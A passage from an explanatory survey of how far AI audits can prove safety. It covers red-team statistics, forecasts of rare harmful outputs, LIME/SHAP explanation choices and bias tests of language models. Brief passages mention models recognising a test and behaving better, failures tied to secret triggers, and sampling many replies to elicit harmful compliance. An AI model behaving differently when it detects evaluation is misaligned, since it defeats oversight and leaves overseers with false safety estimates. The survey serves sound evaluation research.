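| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
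| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The failure rates in the first column are assumptions. The paper did not measure how often any model produces a given kind of harm, and it took its reference rates from published estimates, which are scarce. The table therefore shows what a test of a given size could detect, but not how safe current models are. If a kind of harm has a true rate of 1%, existing benchmarks are large enough to reveal it. If the rate is 0.001%, even 100,000 prompts would miss it more than a third of the time.

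The paper also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose the model's failure rate is either 1% or half of that. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is weak evidence. But the comparison with a single failure can mislead, because one failure may also favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate, for example, would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing just one suggests a lower rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

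All these limits apply to the test distribution, Q, but not necessarily to real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared the wording of two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user messages. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This difference matters less if the auditor is worried about deliberate misuse, since ordinary messages may not resemble real attacks either.

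### Prompts that share a template

The rule of three also assumes independent probes. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts that their makers produced from one template by changing a few words. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the rest, so the other versions add little information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a standard correction from survey research:

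effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0, the prompts are as informative as independent ones. If ρ is 1, all prompts from the same template succeed or fail together.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 versions each. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 149 independent prompts, and the limit on the failure rate under the rule of three rises from 0.57% to about 2%. With ρ = 1, the auditor has in effect run 20 tests, and the limit is 14%. According to the paper, putting the effective number of prompts into the rule gives only a rough answer, so it recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template. With ρ = 0.1, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%, which is still about twice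 the original figure.

An auditor who finds no failures cannot estimate ρ from the results, because all the outcomes are the same. The auditor must take a value from earlier tests in which some prompts failed, or assume a cautious one.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. For Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. The card reports that on four prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. It does not report how many responses did, so a reader cannot work out the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

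### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Many red-teamers write each message in response to the model's last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts such a campaign as a single trial, because the messages depend on one another and all follow from one tester's ideas. If the tester started with a bad idea, all the messages may fail for the same reason. By that count, a campaign of 100 messages with no harmful reply does not support the 3% limit that the rule of three would give for 100 independent trials. It rules out only a success rate above 95% for campaigns of that kind. A second trial requires another tester to start from scratch without seeing the first one's notes.

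A clean campaign, one that produces no harm, can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the procedure separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign produces harm from an unacceptably risky model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean campaign is (1 − q0)/(1 − q1) times as likely if the model is acceptable. If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, the ratio is 9. According to the paper, it would take about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark, all without a failure, to provide as much evidence if an unacceptable model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%.

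If q1 is 90% but q0 is 85%, the ratio is only 1.5, and five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one campaign of the more selective kind. If both rates are 90%, a clean campaign provides no evidence, even though a 90% success rate sounds impressive. Readers therefore need a red team to report both rates, not only how often its procedure succeeds against dangerous models.

These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q1, the red team can try its procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but rarely publish the results. Estimating q0 requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the audited model recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the estimate of q1 from the reference model will be too high.

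### What counts as a failure

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise success rates on different grounds. They accept that red-teaming can prove, without measuring anything, that a failure is possible. But they argue that comparing models or methods by their success rates is valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites them, but they support only part of its argument, because they do not reject success rates as such or require a rate on an acceptable model.

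Success rates are hard to compare when they count different things as a trial. A published comparison of two ways to get a model to comply with harmful requests reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and selected the one that looked most harmful. For the other method, they generated only one response. If a request produces a harmful response 1% of the time, at least one of 392 responses will be harmful 98% of the time. The two figures therefore could not show which method was more effective.

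The other problem is scoring. Red teams often use a language model as a judge to decide which replies are harmful, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here t is the share of harmful replies the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. But the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

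The formula also applies when the judge flags nothing. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the limit after 520 prompts with no flagged replies is about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Wrongly flagged replies are one reason q0 may be well above zero, since a procedure may appear to succeed when it has only drawn odd but harmless answers from an acceptable model.

The prompts may not test for the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published test that were supposed to violate an AI company's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two. A high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a system's safety.

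### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no harmful replies doesn't show whether the model came close to giving one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures in much larger samples. Because a language model's answers vary, each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both get harmless replies in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion.

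The risk in a large deployment depends heavily on the few queries with the highest probabilities. To forecast how high these will go, Jones and colleagues take the following steps:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a sample.
2. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
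4. They extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the relation in step 3 approximately linear.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then about 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with one answer per query would probably have found no failures in the original sample, and the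 rule of three would have given only an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by simulating draws from the observed and predicted probabilities.

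They tested the method on requests, written by another language model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% with a sample of 900 queries and a simulated deployment of 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

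An auditor with only black-box access would find the method harder to use. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's output probabilities, which requires grey-box access. Without that access, the auditor has to sample many answers to each query and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. But a failure with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 500 answers, so this approach can use only queries that fail often enough for failures to show up in a sample of that size.

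The forecasts also depend on future queries coming from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. They suggest sampling past usage or running a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. Even without such changes, the ten highest-scoring queries determine the whole line, and they may not show what happens further out. If a model fails only when a query contains some unusual feature, and no query in the sample contains it, the ten highest scores may give no hint of the failure.

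### Conditions that the probes never meet

The chance that a test misses such a feature depends on the test's exposure, the expected number of probes that meet the condition. If a condition appears in 1 probe in 10,000, a test of 5,000 probes has an exposure of 0.5. The chance that none of those probes meets the condition is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%.

Srivastava uses exposure to set a lower limit on the average error in an estimate of the failure rate in real use. Suppose one self-driving system is always safe and another fails whenever it snows. In 61% of audits with 5,000 probes, no probe involves snow, so the auditor cannot tell the two systems apart. For a driver who meets snow on half of all trips, the true failure rates are 0% and 50%. Any estimate from such an audit would be the same for both systems, so its errors for the two add up to at least 50 percentage points.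 Averaged over all audits, including those with snow probes, the error for at least one of the systems is therefore at least 15 points, whatever method the auditor uses to analyse the results. Srivastava's general theorem gives a lower minimum, about 7.6 points, because its proof uses looser bounds.

Exposure is even less useful when a system only sometimes fails under the condition. If the second system failed on one snowy trip in ten, the 5,000 probes would miss the failure 95% of the time.

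Choosing each probe based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava constructs systems that fail on inputs scattered without pattern, so every new probe has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting one, whatever the auditor has learned. At most half of audits with 5,000 probes would then find a failure. But such inputs are also expected to make up only 1 in 10,000 inputs in real use. A failure condition can be rare in every test but common in use only if it depends on something the auditor doesn't know, such as a secret trigger.

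Snow is a much easier case because the auditor can think of it. A hundred test drives in snow would reveal a system that always fails in snow, just as a targeted test can find a narrow fault that evenly spread tests usually miss. Auditors can therefore list the conditions they consider plausible and count how many probes meet each one. If only two of 5,000 probes were in Swahili, a clean result provides almost no evidence about how the system performs in Swahili.

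Such a list cannot include conditions nobody has thought of. Srivastava's results concern the worst possible systems and do not imply that ordinary models have failures hidden in this way, but a clean test result alone cannot rule them out. Srivastava recommends combining tests with other safeguards, including monitoring after release, when the conditions of real use occur at their actual rate.

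## Altered inputs in explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP

A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the bank's model gave them a high risk score. An auditor with black-box access can look for the reason by altering the application and observing how the score changes. Each altered copy is called a perturbation. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, send many perturbations to a model and use its outputs to calculate an attribution for each feature, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The attributions depend on how the auditor makes the perturbations as well as on the model.

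### How LIME queries a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one output by fitting a simple model that imitates the audited system near the input in question:

1. The auditor divides the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
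2. The auditor makes copies of the input in which randomly chosen parts are missing.
3. The system gives its output for every copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. The auditor fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

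sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies z, plus Ω(g)

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / w²)

Here f is the audited system, x is the original input and z′ records which parts of x the copy z keeps. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for instance by ruling out explanations with more than ten words. D measures distance, and w, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as copies get less like the original.

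In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out test did not reveal this reliance because its messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

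### A threshold explained with near and distant copies

Suppose a model takes one number as input and outputs 1 when the number is above zero and 0 when it is below. To explain the output at x = 1, an auditor draws altered inputs from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation s, weights them equally and fits a straight line to the model's outputs. As the number of altered inputs grows, the slope of the line approaches φ(1/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density.

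| Spread of the copies (s) | Copies below zero | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.18 |

With a spread of 0.25, almost no copies cross the threshold, so the input appears not to matter. The slope is largest when the spread equals the distance to the threshold. At larger spreads it falls again, because the line is fitted to the same step over a wider range. All three slopes describe the model correctly for the copies used to fit them. An applicant who wonders whether a slightly lower income would have changed the decision needs close copies, while one who is about to lose half their income needs more distant ones.

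Weighting copies by their closeness to the original input has the same effect as drawing them with a narrower spread. For example, copies drawn with a spread of 2 and weighted with a kernel width of about 1.63 give an expected slope of 0.24, the same as equally weighted copies drawn with a spread of 1.

The number of copies matters too. With 5,000 copies and a spread of 0.25, about 85% of runs contain no copy below zero and give a slope of exactly 0, while most of the others give about 0.003. *Green LIME* (2025), which uses the design of experiments to choose LIME's copies, calls such differences between runs the most frequent criticism of the method. More copies make the runs agree but do not help the auditor choose the spread. According to *Green LIME*, setting a reasonable kernel width is difficult or even impossible without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface, which an auditor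 with black-box access usually does not know.

Several variants of LIME first learn the distribution of the real data and then draw copies from it, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). Standard LIME [typically ignores how features depend on one another], as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, so its copies may combine an income and a job that never occur together. The same problem arises with SHAP, which has been the subject of most of the dispute.

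### How SHAP fills in missing features

SHAP divides credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in the set S have their real values. With n features in all, the credit for feature i is:

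sum of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all sets S that do not contain i

The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP therefore works as if someone revealed the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in the average output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all orderings. The credits add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

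Most models cannot score an application with blanks in it, so SHAP needs values for the features that are still hidden. It takes them from a background distribution, usually a sample of the training data. There are two main ways to do this:

- Independent replacement takes the hidden values from any background record, whatever the known values are. Then v(S) is the average of f over those combinations.
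- Conditional replacement takes only hidden values that fit the known ones. Then v(S) is the average of f among people who share the applicant's known values.

If an applicant is known to be 22, independent replacement may fill in a pensioner's employment record, while conditional replacement uses the records of other 22-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by assuming that the features are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP tools use independent replacement by default.

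Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so SHAP programs often test only some subsets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but its weights depend only on how many real values a copy keeps. With ten features, a copy with one or nine real values gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five. These weights follow from the Shapley formula, so the auditor has no kernel width to choose, but still has to choose the background and how to replace values.

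### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and it ignores a second feature, x₂. Across all applicants, both features follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For one applicant, both features equal 1, so the model's output is 1. The average outputs are:

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
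|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Conditional replacement then draws x₁ from applicants with x₂ = 1, whose average x₁ is 0.8. Under independent replacement, x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0, whichever comes first. Under conditional replacement, x₂ gets 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.4. x₁ gets 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.6.

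Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is a mistake to credit a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, two yes-or-no features always match and the model uses only the first, yet conditional replacement gives both the same credit. They argue that an explanation should show how setting an input to a given value affects the output. Changing an input to a program does not change the applicant's other characteristics, so the hidden features should keep their usual distribution. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by the method they used as an approximation, and attempts to make SHAP respect correlations more accurately made it worse.

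Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional replacement also assigned credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could lead someone to wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected characteristic.

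Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a theorem that only one way of dividing credit has certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem applies once someone has chosen v(S), and that each choice leads to its own unique credits. The theorem therefore does not determine how to replace hidden features.

Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out. If an auditor uses only records that exactly match the known values, the applicant's own record may be the only one. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, every feature gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Auditors can avoid this by counting similar records as matches or by modelling the relations between features, but the credits then depend on how they do so.

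### Models queried about impossible people

Replacing features independently can produce people who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates.

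Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known effects. Five of the features were equally important, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 records, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. It ranked the features correctly for linear models, and for all three types of model when no features were correlated. The error therefore required both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is common in practice.

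*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP. One of its remedies is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part the prediction doesn't explain. The values are first converted to a normal distribution so the shuffled values stay within the range of the real data. If a Gaussian copula (a standard model of correlation) fits the features, the altered records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

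But this remedy changes what the auditor measures. In the example with x₁ and x₂, unrestricted shuffling attributes all of the output's variance to x₁. Restricted shuffling attributes only 36% to it, because x₂ predicts the other 64%. Both methods attribute none of the variance to x₂, which the model doesn't use. The 36% measures what x₁ adds for someone who already knows x₂, which can be far less than how much the model depends on x₁.

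A loan example in *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows how much impossible records can affect an explanation. The data contained each applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older), although age determines life stage. For a rejected applicant of 35, SHAP with independent replacement gave life stage the most credit for the decision, 0.23. Some of the records used to calculate that figure described people who were 35 and "older". When the paper's method allowed only combinations that obey the database's rules, the credit for life stage fell to zero and age received the most credit.

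The model does use the life-stage column, despite the zero. Independent replacement always gives an unused feature a score of zero, so the 0.23 means that changing life stage altered the output for some records. Those records may all be impossible ones, in which case no real applicant would be affected. An auditor could check by listing the records on which the output changed.

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two kinds of replacement a catch-22. Independent replacement relies on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a discriminatory model can look innocuous on such inputs. Conditional replacement requires the auditor to model how all the features are related, and the credit it assigns to each feature depends on which features the auditor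 lists.

Adding a redundant feature to the list can change how much credit the other features receive. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, that both average zero, and both equal 1 for a certain applicant. A and B each get a credit of 1/2. If the auditor adds a feature C that is always identical to B, conditional replacement gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C, even though the model's output is the same for every real person. If B is ethnicity and C is a perfect proxy for it, adding C cuts the credit for ethnicity by two-thirds. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of a feature's importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

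### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of replacement depends on the question. They recommend independent replacement for finding out how a particular model works. If the goal is to use the model to learn about the world, they recommend conditional replacement, because correlated features may all carry information about the outcome.

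They tested the first case on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and set up to ten of them to the average value in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement. The test favours that method, however. The model was linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model the credit under independent replacement is

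coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

The log odds fall by exactly this amount when the applicant's value becomes average. This confirms that these credits describe the model, but it does not show that real applicants could act on them.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional replacement identified more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did, because it also credited genes that the model had left out. Much of this advantage came from the type of model, since independent replacement also reflected the correlations better when they trained a model that spreads its weight across correlated genes.

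Conditional credit for an unused feature can be useful in an audit. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, ethnicity may still get credit because it is correlated with postcode. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect indirect bias, but note that simpler methods, such as checking the correlations directly, can do the same. An auditor who reports such credit has to make clear that the model never receives ethnicity.

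Chen and colleagues' distinction resolves the dispute over unused features, but only part of Kumar and colleagues' criticism. Chen and colleagues used only linear models, which extrapolate simply, so inputs describing impossible people caused little trouble. A flexible model can behave strangely on inputs it will never receive, and an auditor may not want to count that behaviour even when the question is about the model. Conditional credits also still depend on which features are listed. In Chen and colleagues' mortality data, adding body mass index, which the model did not use, reduced the credit for the features it did use.

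*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise in which features are replaced independently, but the average includes only the copies that fall within a region of realistic inputs. This limits the influence of records of impossible people, but the auditor must decide where the region ends. In the example with x₁ and x₂, suppose a record counts as realistic if the two values differ by less than 1, which is true of 89% of applicants. The unused x₂ then gets a credit of 0.36, almost as much as under conditional replacement. If the limit is 2, which includes 99.8% of applicants, the credit falls to 0.14.

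### Which people to compare the applicant with

Even after choosing a method of replacement, the auditor must decide whose records form the background. Suppose a lending score rises by one point for every $10,000 of income and every $10,000 of savings, and a rejected applicant earns $40,000 and has $10,000 saved. The credits follow from the formula for linear models:

| Background | Average income | Average savings | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
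|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $45,000 | $30,000 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | $80,000 | $35,000 | −4 | −2.5 |

Low savings are the main reason this applicant scored below the average applicant, and low income is the main reason they scored below the average approved applicant. A rejected applicant probably wants the comparison with approved applicants, while a regulator studying how the model treats everyone may want the comparison with all applicants.

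Recent papers treat the choice of background as part of the question an explanation answers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the credit each feature receives. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical processes, recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of assigning credit rests on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite an earlier study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

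Changing the background can also change an explanation when nothing near the applicant has changed. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared two datasets that differed only in a group far from the point being explained. SHAP's credits at that point varied considerably between the two, while LIME's stayed stable. The paper calls this a flaw in SHAP, which it is if the auditor wants to know how the model behaves near the applicant. But SHAP explains how the applicant differs from the background, so its explanation can change when other people in the background do.

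Chance also affects SHAP explanations, because users often draw only about 100 background records. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and drew five such samples. For one neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, one of them about credit, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. The researchers caution that their setup did not control every source of randomness. But the large dataset had only ten features, few enough to test essentially every subset, so most of the disagreement there probably came from the choice of background records.

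The credits changed little between runs, but several features had nearly equal credits, so small changes were enough to reorder them. A rejected applicant who receives only a list of the top three reasons would not know that the credits were so close. The list sometimes changed even for high-confidence predictions.

Summarising the training data as clusters made repeated runs agree much more closely with each other, but moved their results away from those obtained with all the training records. For a decision tree on the large dataset, the top three features differed substantially from the full-data results in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples of 100. Hwang and colleagues point out that a clustered background changes the quantity being estimated, so its credits are not simply worse estimates of the original one. They recommend reporting how explanations vary over several runs,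 which shows the disagreement due to chance but not the effect of choosing one population over another.

### Swapped names and deleted words

Auditors of language models also alter real inputs, often by changing the name on a CV or deleting words from a question. A name swap resembles independent replacement, since it changes one feature and keeps the rest of the CV, which may still point to the original person's background, for example through a language or a community organisation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that nine language models could infer such information from the prose of CVs without names. An auditor who changes only the name measures the effect of the name given the rest of the CV. To measure how the model treats the CVs that members of a group write, the auditor would also have to change other details that tend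 to accompany the name.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name does not isolate a single characteristic, since it may suggest age, class or religion as well as sex or ethnicity. In Cyberey and colleagues' lending experiment, the measured gap between men and women depended heavily on which first names were used. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

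The text around a candidate's name can matter as much as the name itself. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that four models showed little gender bias when they assessed candidates in a simple setting, but all four substantially favoured women when the setting included realistic information about the company.

Changing a name can also alter an answer simply because the text is different. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the effect of a swap with that of harmless rewordings. Suppose swapping names changes 80 of 1,000 hiring decisions and harmless rewording changes 75. Most of the 80 changes may then have nothing to do with the name, but their direction also matters. If 40 candidates lose an offer and 40 gain one, the overall offer rate stays the same. If 75 lose and 5 gain, the rate falls by 7 percentage points,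 which harmless rewording would be unlikely to cause. In summaries of CVs, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) mostly found changes that balanced out. The models described identical qualifications differently depending on the name, but did not consistently favour one group. An audit would miss this instability if it reported only average gaps, and could mistake it for discrimination if it counted only changed answers.

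The way an auditor collects answers can also create a gap. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 comparisons between pairs of CVs, using 620 CVs and nine models. When the models had to pick one CV from each pair, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times another's, far below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires. The researchers attributed the ratio to the format and to the position of the CVs in the prompt rather than to genuine bias.

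Deleting words can create unrealistic inputs, much as altering a person's recorded traits can describe someone who could not exist. An auditor may remove all the nouns from a question and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model relied on them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tried this on three tests that ask whether one statement follows from another. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the questions in each test, and Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer to 90% of the questions in one test. With the original text, the most common answer made up 51% to 64% of responses.

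Part of the lost accuracy therefore came from the models falling back on one answer, not from the missing information. Correcting for this preference recovered up to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Two other models, from the OLMo 3 family, were less affected, so the same deletions can also distort comparisons between models.

LIME tests a model on copies of a message with words deleted, and on average these copies keep only about half the words. If the model defaults to one answer on such fragments, LIME's coefficients will partly describe how it handles broken text. The model may even detect that such text is a test. An auditor can check for this default by looking at the model's answers to the altered copies before fitting the coefficients. If nearly all the heavily cut copies get the same answer, copies missing only one or two words may better show how the model processes the original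 message.

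## Topics, wording and format in tests of language models

Auditors who leave a prompt intact still have to decide how to write it. An auditor testing whether a chat assistant is politically biased about immigration has to choose which questions to ask, whether to write "illegal aliens" or "undocumented immigrants", which language to use, and whether the assistant should pick from four options or write an essay. They also have to decide whether to include a system prompt (standing instructions the model gets before every conversation) and whether to judge the first reply or the tenth. Each decision makes some prompts more likely than others, so each is part of Q.

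Plain wording doesn't make a prompt neutral. One of the neutral questions in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks what role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Naming all three invites a reply that covers them. A calmly worded question about the biggest drawbacks of an open border gives the assistant more room to be one-sided.

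### OpenAI's results on test prompts and on real traffic

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, one emotionally charged liberal and one emotionally charged conservative. In the charged conservative question about the border, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

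GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the replies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The rubric lists five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o reached 0.138 and 0.107, and those for the two GPT-5 models were about 30% lower. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed any sign of political bias.

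These results are consistent because charged prompts make up two-fifths of the test but very little of real use. OpenAI attributes the low traffic figure partly to how seldom users send politically slanted prompts. The test score also measures how severe the bias is, while the traffic figure counts replies that show signs of bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity scored above zero, so that count depends on the score at which a reply is classed as showing signs of bias.

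The traffic figure is a poor guide to replies to political questions, because most replies are about something else. To find the rate among political replies, an auditor would have to divide the overall rate by the share of replies that are political, which OpenAI does not report. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) offer a rough guide to that share in *IssueBench*. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five datasets of real conversations, removed those not in English or clearly irrelevant, and classed 32,100 of the rest as political. That is 1.8% of the total, and it would have been higher if they had counted political prompts in other languages.

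Suppose that at most 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies were biased, that 1.8% were political, and that all the biased replies were political. Fewer than 0.6% of political replies would then be biased. But if one political prompt in a hundred were emotionally charged, these charged prompts would make up 0.018% of traffic, and more than half of the replies to them could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

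OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*). This may be because people judge a model by its replies on politics and ignore those about recipes and spreadsheets.

### Comparing replies to opposite requests

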